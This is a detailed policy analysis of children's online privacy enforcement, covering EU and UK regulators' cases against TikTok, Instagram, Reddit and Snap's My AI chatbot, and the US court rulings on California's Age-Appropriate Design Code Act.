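In September 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Instagram €405 million. Instagram had set the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds to public by default, and had let children switch to business accounts that displayed their email address or phone number. A year later the regulator fined TikTok €345 million over its settings in the last five months of 2020. Children's accounts were public by default, though TikTok made those of 13- to 15-year-olds private just after that period. A "family pairing" feature also let an adult link to a child's account without TikTok checking that the adult was a parent.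 Both companies challenged the decisions in court.

Both fines relied partly on Article 25(2) of the GDPR, which requires companies to make sure that personal data is not available to an indefinite number of people by default. A public account for a 13-year-old plainly conflicts with this, so the fines support the prediction about definite duties. They also show that regulators could punish a public default without an age-appropriate design code, and the UK GDPR contains the same article. The ICO has not fined anyone for a public default, though many platforms had changed their defaults by the time the code took full effect.

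One finding against TikTok was that the app had nudged children towards public settings when they registered and when they posted a video. The Irish regulator had not included this finding in its draft decision. Data protection authorities in Germany objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, instructed Ireland to find a breach of the duty to process data fairly. Fairness is one of the broadest principles in data protection law, so regulators can use it to punish a design trick that no rule describes. But here they did so only after authorities in another country objected, and in a case that already rested on firmer findings.

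The Irish decision also shows how far two regulators can differ on a vague requirement. The ICO had fined TikTok over under-13s who got past its date-of-birth question in the period up to 28 July 2020. The Irish inquiry, which covered the period from 31 July, also examined TikTok's age checks but did not find the checks themselves in breach. The regulators applied different articles, and the European board expressed serious doubts about how well the checks worked. Even so, a company would struggle to tell from the two decisions whether asking for a date of birth was good enough in the summer of 2020.

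### Article 28 of the Digital Services Act

In the EU, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act now also requires online platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, though it exempts small companies. The same article contains the ban on adverts based on profiling minors, which auditors interpreted in different ways. Companies that breach the act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

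In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines explaining the general duty. It recommends making minors' accounts private by default and turning off features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and push notifications. It also recommends that recommender systems give more weight to what children say they want to see than to data on their behaviour, and it rejects self-declaration as a way to establish age. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark, so in practice they work much like rules.

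The Commission's first completed case about minors and addictive design ended quickly and without a fine. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks, including addiction among children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August the Commission made the company's promise to permanently withdraw them legally binding. As in the ICO's cases, the regulator could point to a missing risk assessment, and the rewards were a new feature that TikTok could give up without redesigning its main product.

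The cases about established products have taken longer. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, over issues including addictive design and the protection of minors. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system made TikTok addictive, and that the company had not properly assessed the harm. Companies can reply to preliminary findings or offer changes before the Commission makes a decision. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in March 2026 the Commission began investigating Snapchat over its reliance on self-declared ages and its protection of minors from harmful messages.

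The TikTok finding is the best evidence so far that a regulator can use broad duties against a platform's core design. But the Commission took two years to reach a provisional view and needed powers to demand internal documents. The ICO began investigating TikTok's recommender system a year after the Commission opened its case, and has been waiting for information that TikTok does not yet have to hand over.

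### Has enforcement been too slow and too private?

The 5Rights Foundation considers enforcement of the Children's Code too weak and wants the government to put the code into primary legislation. The ICO could then penalise a breach of one of the code's standards directly, without first having to show a breach of the UK GDPR.

Making the code binding would help most with the standards that have no close equivalent in the GDPR, such as the one on nudge techniques. The Irish case suggests that fairness can cover nudges, but a company has more room to dispute a charge of unfairness than a breach of a rule that names the practice. Binding standards would do less to prevent the delays seen so far. The ICO could already fine companies for public defaults and missing assessments in 2021, and the code's legal status had little to do with the three years that passed before it wrote to MediaLab. Binding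 standards also wouldn't speed up the recommender investigation, which is held up by the rule that suspends an information notice during an appeal. Changing that rule, perhaps by adding a quick hearing on whether the demand is lawful, would be a narrower remedy.

The complaint about secrecy is partly fair. In April 2026 the ICO's *IC-500690-H5T6* (2026) recorded its refusal to release the correspondence it had sent Reddit about the penalty, though it may have had good reason, with an appeal under way. The ICO also blacked out MediaLab's turnover in the published notice, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not whether 7% was the right allowance for the company's size. But the notice sets out the evidence, the company's replies and the reasons for each step of the fine in much more detail than any of the ICO's published audit summaries. Reddit's notice runs to about 200 pages. Other companies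 can learn more from these two notices than from years of private letters, which is a good argument for publishing something like them earlier.

The ICO's defence is that supervision gets results without fines. When it fined Reddit, it pointed to "strong progress" under its supervision programme and said it would keep pushing for changes at platforms that did not comply. User numbers give this defence some support. The platforms that changed something during the programme's first year had about 2 million child users, compared with roughly 700,000 for Reddit and Imgur combined, using the ICO's highest estimate for Imgur. Imgur had also closed to the UK before the ICO fined its owner. Letters are cheaper than a case that may spend years in the tribunals, and companies rarely appeal against advice.

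But the two figures measure different things. A platform counts as changed if it adjusts one setting, while a fine can also influence companies that the ICO never contacts. The ICO used its fines this way. Less than three weeks after fining Reddit, it sent an open letter to social media and video platforms demanding better age checks, and by August Snapchat had promised stricter ones. The Commission was also investigating Snapchat at the time, so the ICO's pressure was not the only influence. Still, the timing suggests that companies take such letters more seriously soon after a fine.

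Kennedys' *What the ICO's decision to fine Reddit means for children's privacy* describes the Reddit case as part of a move away from guidance and informal action. Kennedys represented MediaLab in its case, and law firms have a commercial interest in telling clients that regulators are becoming stricter. The evidence for a lasting change is still thin. It consists of two fines in one month, one on a company that had admitted the breaches and the other under appeal. Both concern age checks and missing assessments. Nobody in the UK has yet had to pay a penalty for a recommender system, nudge or default setting that harmed children.

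## What happened when the UK code was applied to a chatbot?

The ICO's 2023 preliminary notice to Snap concerned My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat that runs on OpenAI's models. The ICO had finished writing the Children's Code three years before ChatGPT came out, so the case is a good test of whether broad duties can deal with an unforeseen product.

The ICO investigated two narrow questions under the UK GDPR: whether Snap's impact assessment met Article 35, and whether Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives the evidence and reasoning in about 60 pages, with many details blacked out.

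### What Snap sent to OpenAI

When someone types a question to My AI, Snap sends it to OpenAI with other information. In July 2023 Snap listed this information as the user's recent questions, whether their stated age was between 13 and 17, their city if they had let Snapchat use their location, and Snap's instructions on how the chatbot should behave. By November the list also included the name and personality the user had given the chatbot, and "Memories", which are short summaries of past conversations. Photos and voice notes sent to My AI went to OpenAI too.

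Microsoft supplied the adverts. If Snap's software detected that a user might want to buy something, Snap sent Microsoft the user's question and age group, an identifier, and technical details such as the IP address. Microsoft then produced an advert to fit the conversation. Its contract with Snap barred it from using the data to profile users.

Snap classified users only by whether they were under 18, using the lower of the age they declared and the age its software inferred. This is better than self-declaration alone, since a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 may still get the teenage version. But the ICO published no figures on how often the inference was right. Snap also gave 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds the same label, although the law behind the code stresses that children's needs change with age.

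Snap used several filters:

- It checked each reply against a list of terms and showed an error message if it found a match.
- It answered questions on certain subjects with vetted information and self-help resources.
- It scanned photos, and gave a generic reply if it detected certain kinds of content.
- It used the age label to instruct the model to be careful with teenagers on subjects such as alcohol.
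- It made the chatbot refuse to write essays, so that teenagers would not use it to do their homework.

The ICO blacked out the subjects and most of the instructions, so outsiders can't tell how strict these filters were. A child can misspell a word to get past a filter on what they type, but not past one on the model's replies. Even so, a list of terms will miss bad advice written in ordinary words.

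### From launch to closure

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Snap began considering a generative AI feature |
| 24 February | Snap completed its first impact assessment |
| 27 February | Snap launched My AI for subscribers to Snapchat+, its paid version |
| 17 March | Snap asked the ICO for a meeting, with My AI on the draft agenda |
| 13 April | Second assessment |
| 19 April | Snap released My AI to all UK users |
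| 20 April | Snap met the ICO |
| 19 May | The ICO formally demanded every version of the assessment; Snap's third version has the same date |
| 26 May | Fourth assessment |
| 23 June | The ICO told Snap that it was under investigation |
| 6 October | The ICO issued its provisional notice |
| 22 November | Snap sent the ICO a fifth assessment |
| 14 December | The ICO held a hearing with Snap |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO closed the case |

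Snap launched My AI at most two months after first considering the idea, and finished its first assessment three days before the launch. It sometimes tries out new features on subscribers, who are its most engaged users, and in this case many of them were children. Between 1 March and 18 April, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the UK. They were about 13% of its monthly users in April, when Snap opened it to everyone. Daily and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, but teenagers seem to have made up a larger share of users during the trial than after the full release.

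Snap first declined to share its assessment, calling it a "live document" and offering to answer the ICO's published questions for AI developers instead. The ICO then used its power to demand information. Snap sent redacted versions, the ICO objected, and by 5 June the ICO had complete copies of all four assessments, 17 days after the demand. TikTok appealed against a similar demand about its recommender system, and that investigation stalled. The ICO moved quickly on My AI partly because Snap handed over its documents without appealing.

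### The four provisional failings

The ICO provisionally found that the first four versions of Snap's impact assessment fell short on all four things that Article 35 requires an assessment to contain.

| What the law requires | What the ICO thought was missing | What Snap added in the fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how the company uses data | How Snap used conversations for advertising, how long it kept data, and how much sensitive data it handled | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft do, with retention periods and user numbers |
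| An assessment of whether the use is necessary and proportionate | How generative AI changed the data that people shared, compared with an ordinary search box | A comparison with older services, including whether people would reveal more to a chatbot |
| An assessment of the risks | The risks of showing adverts to teenagers, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, and of users not understanding what happens to their data | Seven general risks with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for 13- to 17-year-olds |
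| Measures to address the risks | Any extra protection for teenagers, and any explanation of the internal policies Snap relied on | Measures specific to teenagers and details of its security controls |

The earlier assessments had rated risks in single words without giving reasons. Snap had written that the dangers would be "compounded" for teenagers, but its first two assessments contained no extra measures for them. Its first three assessments also relied on a notice warning first-time users of My AI not to share confidential or sensitive information. In 2023, Snap moved that warning from the notice to a support page without explaining why, although it had evidence that users were sharing such information.

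In the fifth version, Snap considered what each of the 15 standards of the Children's Code meant for teenagers using My AI. It rated the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content, including adverts, as high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its rating of the risk that they would not understand how the chatbot used their data fell from high to low. Snap also recognised that teenagers might overshare, or become isolated by depending on My AI for emotional support. That risk came from the product's purpose, since an internal Snap document from April 2023 had presented the chatbot as an "AI best friend".

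### A rating that Snap called a mistake

In all four early assessments, Snap recorded that the risk to 13- to 17-year-olds would remain high after its safeguards, and marked that risk as "accepted". Because of that rating, Snap should have consulted the ICO before the launch, but it did not.

Snap replied that the rating was a clerical error. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had settled on "medium" in meetings just before the launch, but someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed the mistake when copying it into later versions. The ICO noted that this was odd for a process Snap described as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and found no breach of the duty to consult.

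The assessment looks like a weak safeguard whether or not the record was right. If it was right, Snap released a product it considered highly risky for children without consulting the regulator. If it was wrong, no one at Snap read the most important line about children closely enough to correct it, through four versions of the assessment and a release to every UK user.

### Why Snap had to answer for OpenAI's model

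Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf. Snap decided to put a chatbot in Snapchat, chose what data to send with each question and set the purposes for using it, which included personalisation and advertising. The ICO therefore treated Snap as the controller, and OpenAI and Microsoft as its processors.

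The only dispute was over which Snap company was responsible. The ICO had addressed its provisional notice to both the American parent, Snap Inc., and its London subsidiary. It later accepted that the parent made all the decisions and was the sole controller.

Treating Snap as responsible for the chatbot gave the ICO one company to deal with, which already had a relationship with the children concerned. But Snap then had to assess the risks of a model it had not built. The ICO did not examine how OpenAI had trained the model or how OpenAI used data for its own purposes. A wider question is whether this division of responsibility suits other uses of general-purpose AI.

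### What the ICO did not examine

The ICO limited its conclusion to the adequacy of the fifth assessment on 22 November 2023 and the duty to consult. It expressly made no finding on several matters that affect children more directly:

- whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data, including sensitive data about health or sexuality
- whether Snap kept data for too long, although it kept most conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account
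- whether Snap was right that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine
- whether the rest of Snap's use of data for My AI complied with the law

Snap's view that people would be more tentative is doubtful. The ICO cited a log of problems with My AI's responses from April to June 2023 as evidence that Snap was handling data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The log doesn't show how common this was, but it shows that some people were not very cautious. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question but did not endorse Snap's answer.

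The legal test explains much of this restraint. The ICO relied on a High Court ruling that an organisation has to "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry", and fails if its approach is plainly false or clearly lacking. A regulator applying that test checks whether a company has thought seriously about a risk, and doesn't have to decide whether the company reached the right answer. The ICO reported no tests of its own on what My AI told teenagers.

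### Did the case protect teenagers or improve a document?

Supporters of principles-based regulation can point to how quickly the ICO acted. It demanded documents from Snap less than 12 weeks after My AI launched and issued a provisional notice just over seven months after the launch. Parliament did not have to pass a law on chatbots first. By comparison, the ICO took almost three years from the end of the code's transition period to write to MediaLab about Imgur, a conventional website. But Snap had brought My AI to the ICO's attention, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly the ICO would have found a company that kept quiet.

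The opposite reading is that the ICO obtained a better risk assessment for a product that stayed on the market. *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) had warned that a final notice could stop Snap offering My AI to UK users until it completed an adequate assessment. The ICO never issued a final notice, and its decision records no withdrawal of the chatbot. Snap was still counting UK users in September 2023, and it revised its notice for new users in December. For almost nine months, from the launch to 22 November, Snap ran the chatbot without an assessment that the ICO considered adequate.

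The product did change in small ways. Snap rewrote the notice shown to first-time users of My AI, and told teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. In February 2024 it told the ICO that parents could now switch the chatbot off through Snapchat's parental controls, called Family Centre. But Wood had found low use of such tools elsewhere. It is hard to tell how much else changed. Snap described its age label more fully in November than in July, but the label itself may not have changed.

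Only paying subscribers could remove My AI from the top of their list of chats. Snap counted the chatbot as "off by default" because it collected data only when someone used it, but a 14-year-old who saw an "AI best friend" above all their real friends every time they opened the app might not consider it off. The code's standards on defaults and nudge techniques both seem relevant to this design, but the ICO did not decide whether Snap had met them.

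The second reading is closer to what happened. The legal duty covered the chatbot without amendment, as Kaplow and Black would expect, but the ICO enforced the part that is easiest to check on paper. Snap, rather than the ICO, applied the principle of children's best interests to My AI. The case also fits the prediction that companies struggle to know what a broad duty requires of a new product. Snap wrote four assessments that the ICO judged inadequate, then satisfied the regulator 47 days after receiving a list of what was missing.

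That figure also suggests that a proper assessment before the launch would have taken Snap weeks rather than years, although by then it had months of earlier work and questions to build on. If companies had been required to give the ICO an adequate assessment before releasing a chatbot to children, Snap would have had to do that work before the launch. The ICO would also have had to review many more assessments, most of them for products that turned out to be harmless.

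The law firm Slaughter and May thought some would see the outcome as a "win-win", since it reduced the risks without a fine or a long appeal. It also warned that companies might learn to comply only when the ICO intervened, though it thought the lenient treatment might have been a reward for Snap's early approach. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO called the investigation a "warning shot" and promised to keep monitoring My AI. The ICO fined Reddit and MediaLab in 2026, but those companies had not assessed the risks to children during most of the period at issue. Companies still don't know whether they will be penalised for a poor assessment that they quickly repair after a complaint.

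### Replika, Grok and Novi

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted in a different order with the companion chatbot Replika. On 2 February 2023, weeks before My AI launched, it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop using the data of people in Italy. A main concern was that Replika had no real age checks. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis, giving users inadequate information and failing to check ages, although the company said it excluded minors.

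The Italian and British regulators were applying almost identical laws. As in Black's account of financial regulation, the wording doesn't explain why the Italian regulator halted a chatbot and the British one asked for a better assessment. But Replika was a specialised companion app, while My AI was one feature of a service with 21 million monthly users in the UK, and Snap had at least attempted an assessment.

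Online safety law has had more trouble with scope. In 2026 Ofcom investigated X over sexualised images people had made with its chatbot, Grok. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. The providers of two chatbots that are equally risky for a child can therefore have different legal duties. In December 2026 the government began consulting on how to close this gap.

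The ICO did not face that obstacle when it opened its own investigation into X and its sister company xAI over Grok in February 2026, because data protection law applies whenever a company uses personal data. The obstacle matches the prediction that law written around older products would cover only the features a new product shares with them. Parliament had defined the Online Safety Act's scope by functions such as search and sharing between users. That definition caused the problem, since many of the Act's duties are broad.

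Where a chatbot does fall within the Act, a narrow duty can give Ofcom an easier case. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that in January Ofcom began investigating Novi, a company whose character chatbots had 100,000 to 300,000 monthly UK users. Ofcom is asking whether Novi broke the requirement for services that allow pornography to use highly effective age checks, so it doesn't have to decide whether an artificial companion is good for a 15-year-old.

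### How many children use chatbots

Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September 2026. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The equivalent figure for adults was 64%. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the ages for the 81% figure as 11 to 17, while the headline of Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives no age range.

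About 35% of the children who used chatbots did so every day. Of all the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, which is roughly 7% of all the online children surveyed. Role-play was more common, and just over a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had done it with a chatbot, according to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026).

Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots consider tech to be a 'friend'* (2026) reports a poll for Vodafone of children aged 11 to 16, in which 31% of those who had used a chatbot agreed that it was like a friend. Children may agree with that description without having gone to the chatbot for friendship. These figures don't measure harm, but they show that the risk Snap described in its fifth assessment, of teenagers depending on a chatbot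 for emotional support, is relevant to a large group.

Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, had used a chatbot, although the most popular ones require users to be at least 13. If British children behave similarly, the ICO's reasoning against Reddit would seem to apply to chatbot companies too, and the ICO could make that case without judging any conversations.

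### Do regulators need new standards for chatbots?

The 5Rights Foundation thinks the main problem is enforcement. It argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that the code's 15 standards already require AI companies to collect less data, stop profiling and manipulating children, set protective defaults and explain their systems in ways children understand. It criticises the ICO for "piecemeal enforcement" of a few standards at a time, and points out that the ICO has not confirmed any service as fully compliant.

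That last point is weak evidence, since the ICO's supervision programme covered only selected issues and did not aim to certify whole services. But My AI supports the rest of the argument. Snap could apply all 15 standards to a chatbot without anyone rewriting them. The ICO left several questions open, such as the chatbot's fixed place at the top of the chat list, but the existing standards already covered these, so it could have pursued them without a new code.

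The code may be less useful against emotional dependence. It covers how a company uses children's data, including a chatbot's memory of past conversations. But a chatbot can also encourage dependence through its tone and constant availability, which are harder to treat as a data problem. The standard on detrimental use of data depends on evidence of harm or on existing codes and advice, and researchers are still establishing how often children come to depend on chatbots and how this affects them.

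An assessment done before launch also has limits. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only through continued use, so nobody can fully specify them in advance. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, raises a related concern about how a relationship develops over time, even if no single message is harmful. Snap's assessors could predict that some teenagers would rely too heavily on My AI, but they could not know which ones or how soon.

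The ICO could address part of this under existing law by asking companies to update their assessments with evidence from real use, such as how many teenagers talk to the chatbot late at night or return to it repeatedly when distressed. Collecting that evidence would mean monitoring children's private conversations, which the code's standard on data minimisation discourages. Companies could limit the intrusion by studying small samples or publishing only totals, but the ICO would still have to decide how much monitoring is justified, which it did not have to do in the My AI case.

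## Can broadly worded duties survive in court?

California turned much of the UK's Children's Code into state law in 2022, and federal judges have blocked all or part of that law since September 2023. They objected to several phrases, including "best interests", the basis of the code's first standard.

### From a code to a statute

The legislature unanimously passed the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the Northern District of California wrote that legislators had taken the Act's provisions directly from the UK and left the courts to decide whether they were compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

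The Act contains ten duties and eight prohibitions, most of which match a standard in the UK code. It covers for-profit companies above a certain size, such as those with annual revenue of more than $25 million, if children under 18 are likely to use their services.

Breaching the UK code only helps the ICO to show that a company broke data protection law, whereas breaching California's Act is itself unlawful. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $2,500 per affected child if the breach is negligent and $7,500 if it is intentional. With 100,000 affected children, the penalty could reach $250 million or $750 million, far more than any fine the ICO has imposed under data protection law for children's use of a service. However, the Act gives companies 90 days to fix a problem if they have substantially met their duties on impact assessments.

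### Why NetChoice sued

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022, about 18 months before the Act was due to take effect. It argued that the Act restricted speech, was too vague, allowed unreasonable searches by exposing companies' internal communications, interfered with trade between states, and conflicted with two federal laws. Courts have relied on the first two arguments in ruling against the Act.

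On its page about the case, NetChoice adds that the Act would take decisions away from parents and would make children less safe by requiring companies to collect sensitive data to work out users' ages. Many of NetChoice's members have a commercial interest in the case because they make money from the data and design features that the Act restricts.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2023 | District court | Blocked the whole Act |
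| 16 August 2024 | Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California | Kept the block on impact assessments and provisions tied to them, and lifted the rest |
| 13 March 2025 | District court | Blocked the whole Act again |
| 12 March 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Kept the block on five more provisions and lifted the rest |

All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions, which are temporary orders based largely on who is likely to win. No court has yet given a final judgment on the Act.

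In 2023 Judge Freeman reasoned that limits on collecting and using data regulate speech because they restrict the flow of information. She applied the more lenient test that courts use for commercial speech, but found that every provision NetChoice had challenged would probably fail it.

The Supreme Court then made cases like this harder to win. NetChoice had brought a "facial" challenge, which asks a court to block a law for everyone, not just one company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court held that a court hearing such a free-speech challenge must work out everything the law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Neither Freeman nor the parties had done this.

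### Why reports on harm count as speech

The impact assessment requirement failed even under the stricter approach. The Act required a company to write a report on each service that children were likely to use, plan how to reduce any risks it found before children got access, and give the report to the attorney general on request. The report had to address eight questions where relevant, including whether the service could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content".

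In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California's requirement for companies to assess and mitigate the risk of children seeing harmful material online probably violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that the requirement made companies state opinions on a controversial subject and censor material on the state's behalf. The state had argued that a company could assess the risk without judging any content, and gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material about them. The court replied that assessing that risk requires deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful.

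The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught families to use them, or relied on existing criminal law. The reports' confidentiality made no difference, because the First Amendment can also protect people from having to speak to the government.

The judges did not reject all impact assessments. They contrasted these reports with a California privacy rule that requires large companies to make a factual count of requests to delete or correct data. They also left open whether the law could require a company to report only on features that prolong use, or on its collection of sensitive data. The limits of the ruling matter well beyond children's services, because Privacy World's *Are Data Practice Risk Assessments at Risk in the US* (2024) notes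 that 18 of the 20 state privacy laws at the time required assessments for some high-risk uses of data.

British law required Snap to consider, in its fifth assessment of My AI, whether teenagers would see unsuitable content. Under the ruling, California probably could not make Snap write that part, though it might be able to require the parts on what data the chatbot collects and how long Snap keeps it.

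### Which words were too vague

In March 2025 Freeman blocked the whole Act again, this time on a new theory about its scope. In case that ruling was overturned, she also ruled on seven individual provisions and found most of them too vague. When the case returned to the appeals court, the same three judges agreed with her on five of the seven.

Under the vagueness doctrine, a law is invalid if ordinary people can't reasonably tell what it forbids, or if it invites officials to enforce it arbitrarily. Judges apply the doctrine more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure where the limits are may say less than the law allows.

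Four of the five provisions restrict how companies use children's data. They prohibit harmful uses, profiling by default, collecting or sharing unnecessary data, and using data for a new purpose. The fifth bans certain uses of "dark patterns", interfaces designed to undermine users' choices. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit found fault with two phrases.

California's law barred companies from using data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child". California gave examples such as using a child's data to put them in contact with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The judges thought these were extreme cases and asked about less clear ones, such as lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The words "a child" also troubled them, because a service with millions of young users might be liable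 for its effect on just one.

California's law let companies do some otherwise forbidden things if they had a compelling reason that served the "best interests of children". The state pointed out that its family courts have long used the phrase. But a family judge decides what is best for one child after hearing evidence about that child, while a company would have to decide in advance for every child who might use its service.

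The judges' second objection is similar to Kaplow's distinction between deciding what a law requires before people act and deciding it afterwards. Family courts can use a very broad principle because they apply it to known facts. California expected companies to apply the same principle themselves, with a penalty for each child if they got it wrong.

California also argued that companies were protected because they were liable only for harm they had "reason to know" about. The judges had accepted a similar argument in an earlier case about selling chemicals with reason to believe that the buyer would make illegal drugs. In that case it was clear what the seller had to know, but a company covered by California's law could know exactly what its product did and still be unsure whether the effect counted as "material detriment".

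The ruling blocked more than the vague phrases. California law defines "dark pattern", and the ban forbids using one to get children to give up unnecessary data, to get them to give up privacy protections, or to lead them into harmful actions. NetChoice had told Freeman that it was not challenging the first two prohibitions as vague, but the injunction blocks all three.

"Best interests" appears only in the exceptions to the Act's bans, so a company that never collects unnecessary data doesn't need to know what the phrase means. Supporters of the Act can reasonably say that the judges blocked a clear prohibition because of an exception that exists to help companies, though a company that wants to use the exception still can't tell whether it applies. California might therefore have been safer in court with a stricter law that had no exception.

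### Why scope and age estimation fared better

Freeman now theorized that the definition of a service "likely to be accessed by children" depended on the service's content. If so, all the duties on such services would face strict scrutiny.

The definition lists six indicators, including cartoons, music or celebrities that appeal to children, adverts aimed at them, and evidence that a significant number of them use the service. The appeals judges held that any one is enough. A taxi app or a payment service could therefore fall under the Act because many teenagers use it, whatever its content. NetChoice lost on this point because it had focused on companies that publish content and had not shown how the Act would affect other companies.

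The judges did not say the definition was constitutional. NetChoice can try again with better evidence, although an earlier ruling suggested that surveying every kind of service might be unrealistic. It could also challenge the Act on behalf of particular members, which the judges suggested would have been easier.

The duty to estimate ages requires "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks", wording almost identical to standard 3 of the UK code. Freeman had decided in 2025 that this duty was not too vague, although it sounds at least as open as some of the provisions that failed. Freeman reasoned that a company knows what task it has to do and is unsure only how precisely to do it. Lawmakers can use this distinction when drafting, since judges may accept uncertainty about how well a company must do something but are less likely to accept it about what the company must do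 or avoid.

Freeman had blocked the age-estimation duty on free-speech grounds instead. The appeals judges lifted that block because the duty does not mention restricting content, and companies can avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections meant for children. They sent the issue back to Freeman, partly because the risks companies would weigh when estimating ages might include the content risks from the blocked reports.

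### What California can enforce

After the 2026 ruling, the position is as follows:

| Provision | Closest UK standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments, plans to reduce risks, and giving them to the state | 2 | Blocked as compelled speech |
| 90 days to fix a problem | None | Blocked because it depends on the assessments |
| Ban on harmful uses of data | 5 | Blocked as vague |
| Limits on profiling, unnecessary data and new uses of data | 8, 9, 12 | Blocked as vague |
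| Ban on dark patterns | 13 | Blocked as vague |
| Age estimation | 3 | Not blocked, but back before the district court |
| Enforcing published terms | 6 | Apparently not blocked, but open to argument |
| High privacy by default | 7 | Not blocked |
| Clear privacy information | 4 | Not blocked |
| Signal to children when someone monitors them | 11 | Not blocked |
| Tools for privacy rights and complaints | 15 | Not blocked |
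| Limits on precise location data | 10 | Not blocked |
| Limits on reusing data collected to estimate age | None | Not blocked |

The legal status of the duty to enforce published terms is unclear. Freeman had blocked it, and the state did not appeal on that point. The appeals judges said it was not at issue, but their order lifted everything in her injunction except the block on the five provisions. Freeman was concerned that the state could decide what a company's own policies meant, such as a newspaper's request for "respectful language" in comments. The ICO has mostly applied the equivalent standard to minimum ages of 13, where that problem hardly arises.

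The duty to set high privacy by default has an exception that uses the phrase "best interests of children", which the judges found too vague elsewhere. But NetChoice did not challenge this duty separately in its second request for an injunction.

Provisions that are not blocked may still be unenforceable in practice. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that California had agreed to hold off enforcement during the previous round of the case, and thought the Act might remain unenforceable for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge. The entire Act could still be struck down if the courts find that legislators would not have passed it without the 90-day period for fixing problems, which is now blocked. Freeman had reached that conclusion, but the appeals judges thought the evidence was too thin and told her to look again. They noted that the legislature had made other significant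 changes to the bill when it added the period, so nobody can be sure which change won the votes.

### Who won?

Both sides claimed victory in 2026. NetChoice says five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked and the sixth, on age estimation, is "hanging by a thread". Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that supported the state in court, called the ruling "a huge win for California kids and families" in its *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026).

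NetChoice's count is accurate for the provisions in the appeal but omits those that NetChoice did not challenge. Of the Act's 18 duties and prohibitions, nine are blocked and nine are not, counting the duty to enforce published terms as not blocked. The blocked half matters more because it includes the provisions most likely to affect recommender systems and advertising. The surviving provisions include those on default settings and location, which large platforms had mostly changed already in response to the UK code or pressure from the ICO.

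The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that also supported the state, argues that California can repair the Act. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* says the judges objected to particular words in the limits on data and dark patterns, and did not find that these provisions burdened speech. Legislators could remove the vague words and keep the substance. Removing "best interests" would be easy because it appears only in exceptions, but removing "materially detrimental" would be harder because the ban on harmful uses of data has little content without it. NetChoice could also revive its free-speech arguments, which the judges did not need to decide in 2026, against the repaired provisions.

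Johnson (2026), a lawyer who wrote Common Sense Media's brief in the case, draws broader advice from the ruling in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. She recommends defining a law's scope by its audience or by design features, and either avoiding terms like "best interests" or defining them clearly. She also recommends age estimation that protects privacy and leaves people options, and would treat age checks that trigger extra privacy protection separately from those that restrict content.

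### The codes in other states

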